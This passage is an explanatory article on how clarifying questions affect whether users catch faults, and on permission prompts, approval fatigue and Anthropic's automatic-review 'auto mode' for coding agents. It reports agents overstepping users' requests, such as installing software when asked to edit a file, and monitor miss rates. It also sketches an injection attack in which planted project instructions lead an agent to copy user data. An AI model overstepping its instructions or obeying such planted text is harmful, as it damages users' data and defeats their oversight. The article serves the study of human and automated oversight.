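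The comparison between the two groups is weaker evidence that people overlooked faults. Participants described the fault in 30% of faulty answers when they had been asked questions and 38% when they had not, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.14). Participants could also have noticed a fault and accepted the answer anyway. Those who had not been asked questions had an extra reason to request changes, because the answer was less likely to suit them. They requested a change for reasons of taste on 19% of all answers, compared with 11% in the other group.

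People didn't always act on the problems they noticed. Participants accepted 24% of the faulty paragraphs in which they later said they had noticed the fault, and 90% of those in which they said they had only suspected one. They described what they had noticed after the researchers explained each fault, so some may have remembered noticing more than they did.

### Being asked, or getting a better fit

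The experiment can't show that answering questions itself made people less careful. The assistant always followed the participant's preference on parts it had asked about, and chose one of the two options at random on the rest. A person with a definite preference on all three parts would therefore get a fully matching answer half the time with questions, but only one time in eight without them (½ × ½ × ½).

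A closer match to what people wanted could explain much of the result. Someone who wanted to install the lock themselves but reads a recommendation to hire a fitter will probably reread that paragraph, and may then notice the delivery date, while someone who reads what they hoped for has less reason to reread it. The comparison between covered and uncovered parts has the same problem, since only the covered parts were certain to match.

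Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving some people a well-fitting answer without asking them anything, for instance by using their preferences from an unrelated survey weeks earlier. If these people also missed more faults, an assistant that remembers its users could have the same effect without asking any questions. Zheng and colleagues argue that their combined test is still realistic because an assistant normally uses the replies it gets.

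They suspect that both explanations are partly right. Their argument that the questions themselves have an effect rests on grounding, psychologists' term for how people in a conversation establish that they understand each other well enough to go on. This process is normally complete once someone has asked a question, received a reply and shown that they have taken it into account. When an assistant asks who will fit the lock and then recommends accordingly, the whole subject of installation can feel settled. But the exchange has established only that the assistant knows who will fit the lock, and it may not have checked when the parts will arrive.

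Participants' ratings fit this account. On seven-point scales, those who had answered questions felt that the assistant understood their requirements and preferences better (5.4 versus 4.9) and felt less need to double-check its plans (5.1 versus 5.7). They also reported having fewer requirements and preferences to keep track of, although everyone had the same list of requirements. A better fit could explain why people felt understood, but it less obviously explains why they thought there was less to check.

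General trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly between the groups, but 81% of those who had answered questions agreed that being asked made them trust the final response more. They may have become more confident in that response without changing their view of the assistant. A developer who measured only general trust would have missed the change in behaviour.

Familiarity may also explain some of the time saved, since people who had already thought about installation could read about it faster, but it doesn't readily explain why they accepted more faults there.

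### Getting people to look again

Zheng and colleagues suggest three remedies, none of which they tested. An assistant could show which parts of its answer reflect the user's preferences, which requirements it has checked and what it has only assumed. Simply marking installation as "covered" could make matters worse by confirming the impression that it needs no more attention. The assistant could also check its work more carefully in the parts it has asked about, since users may be less likely to check them. This last remedy seems the safest because it doesn't depend on the user's attention.

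The third remedy is to ask the user another question. After recommending a lock, the assistant could ask the user to compare the delivery date with the deadline. The user would then be judging the recommendation, rather than stating a preference as they do when they answer a clarifying question.

Some evidence suggests that people respond differently to questions that make them think. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) examines questions that probe reasons, assumptions or alternatives, such as "What assumptions are you making?" In three large collections of chatbot conversations, users wrote longer and more exploratory replies after these questions than after routine ones about context or format. The researchers matched conversations on topic and earlier behaviour, but chatbots may still ask probing questions mostly of people who are already inclined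 to explore. The study also didn't test whether these users found more errors.

The experiment on everyday decisions was also limited, because nobody had to use the lock they chose and each answer was only about 200 words long. People might check more carefully when their own money is at stake, or less carefully when an answer runs to several pages. Asking them to check may also stop working if it happens too often, as programmers' experience suggests.

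### Coding agents that stop to ask

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. It may ask for clarification when the user's intent is unclear, or for permission when it has chosen a next step that needs approval.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. It also did so more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic attributes this partly to training that rewards the model for pausing in ambiguous situations instead of making assumptions.

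The model asks more often on hard tasks, which suggests that it can detect its own uncertainty to some degree, but the company acknowledges that the model may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The timing of questions also affects whether tasks succeed. *SWE-Clar* (2026) compares agents that finish their questions before coding with agents that can also ask while coding. With one model, 30 tasks succeeded only when the questions came first, and seven only when the agent could keep asking. With another model, the figures were 29 and three. The agents apparently had trouble incorporating late answers into code they had already written.

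Claude Code most often stopped to offer users a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of its stops. Users may check the approach they chose less carefully than the rest of the work. Nobody appears to have tested this with programmers, who can also run the code to see whether it works.

Users interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns when they were new to it and in about 9% when they had more experience (a turn is the work the agent does before it stops). In an example from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, a user asked an agent to update a text file, but it began installing software. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word.

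Experienced users also turned on automatic approval for every action more often, in over 40% of sessions compared with about 20% for new users. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble. This is plausible, but interruptions reveal only the problems that users noticed. The 17% of interruptions that happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much had nothing to do with errors.

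### What a nearly automatic yes conveys

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. At these rates, an answer carries at most 0.96 bit of information on average for a plan and 0.19 bit for a permission prompt.

If nearly all the commands are safe, a careful reviewer will approve nearly all of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. An approval is informative only if the same person would have refused a dangerous command. Anthropic had a research company test whether people would refuse one, using 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in a study, but not what it was measuring.

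Only 13.6% of reviewers refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If 10 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous, reviewers who catch 13.6% of them will stop one or two and approve the rest, so the share of dangerous commands falls from 1% overall to about 0.9% among those approved. After a long session, approval would be even weaker evidence that a command is safe.

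The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may be more careful when their own files are at risk, but surveys of working programmers suggest that the problem also occurs outside the laboratory. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Checking the code can't make up for this, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the finished program. Developers who knew about security incidents or risky practices were more likely to approve actions without close review, perhaps because they use agents more.

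Part of the problem is that the prompts give people little information to check. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives an example of a short command that authorises more than it shows. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

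A plan is easier to judge than individual commands because it concerns decisions that users normally make. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do in a typical session, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Asking them to approve individual commands therefore means asking them to judge work they have mostly delegated.

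Habitual approval also makes bad training data. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so systems shouldn't treat them as a stable preference. If someone approves 50 deletions without reading them, a system that learns from each approval will infer that the person is happy for it to delete files. Refusals can also mislead, because someone who says "no" might be rejecting one command or the agent's whole approach. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say which they mean.

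### Asking for permission less often

Many users had already found ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. In a small study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. The paper's proposed system keeps the button but limits what each click allows, so a hasty answer does less damage.

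Anthropic tried several ways to have its agent ask users for approval less often. One, a sandbox where the agent can work freely within set limits, cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Another was Plan Mode, in which the user reviews and edits the whole plan before work begins.

Having people make decisions up front doesn't always help, though. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that people wrote in advance blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to a model.

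In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review, which it calls auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the process. The agent can read files and edit code within the project without review. For riskier actions, a separate model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve something. If the reviewing model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

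Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. It stopped 800 that a person had approved and allowed only six that a person had refused. In an earlier test on real work inside Anthropic, it blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions by mistake. It also missed 17% of 52 cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might have asked the agent to tidy up a proposed code change without meaning to let it overwrite the change's history. In other cases, the user had approved something similar once. The model can therefore misread past approvals in the way Salerno and colleagues warn about.

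Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that constant requests for approval don't keep people safe. But he notes that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent evidence about deliberate attacks. For example, an attacker might write project instructions that get the agent to run a harmless-looking package, which secretly copies the user's data. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

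Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Testers caught only about one dangerous command in six even early in a session, before they had seen many prompts, although fewer prompts should make it easier to take each one seriously.
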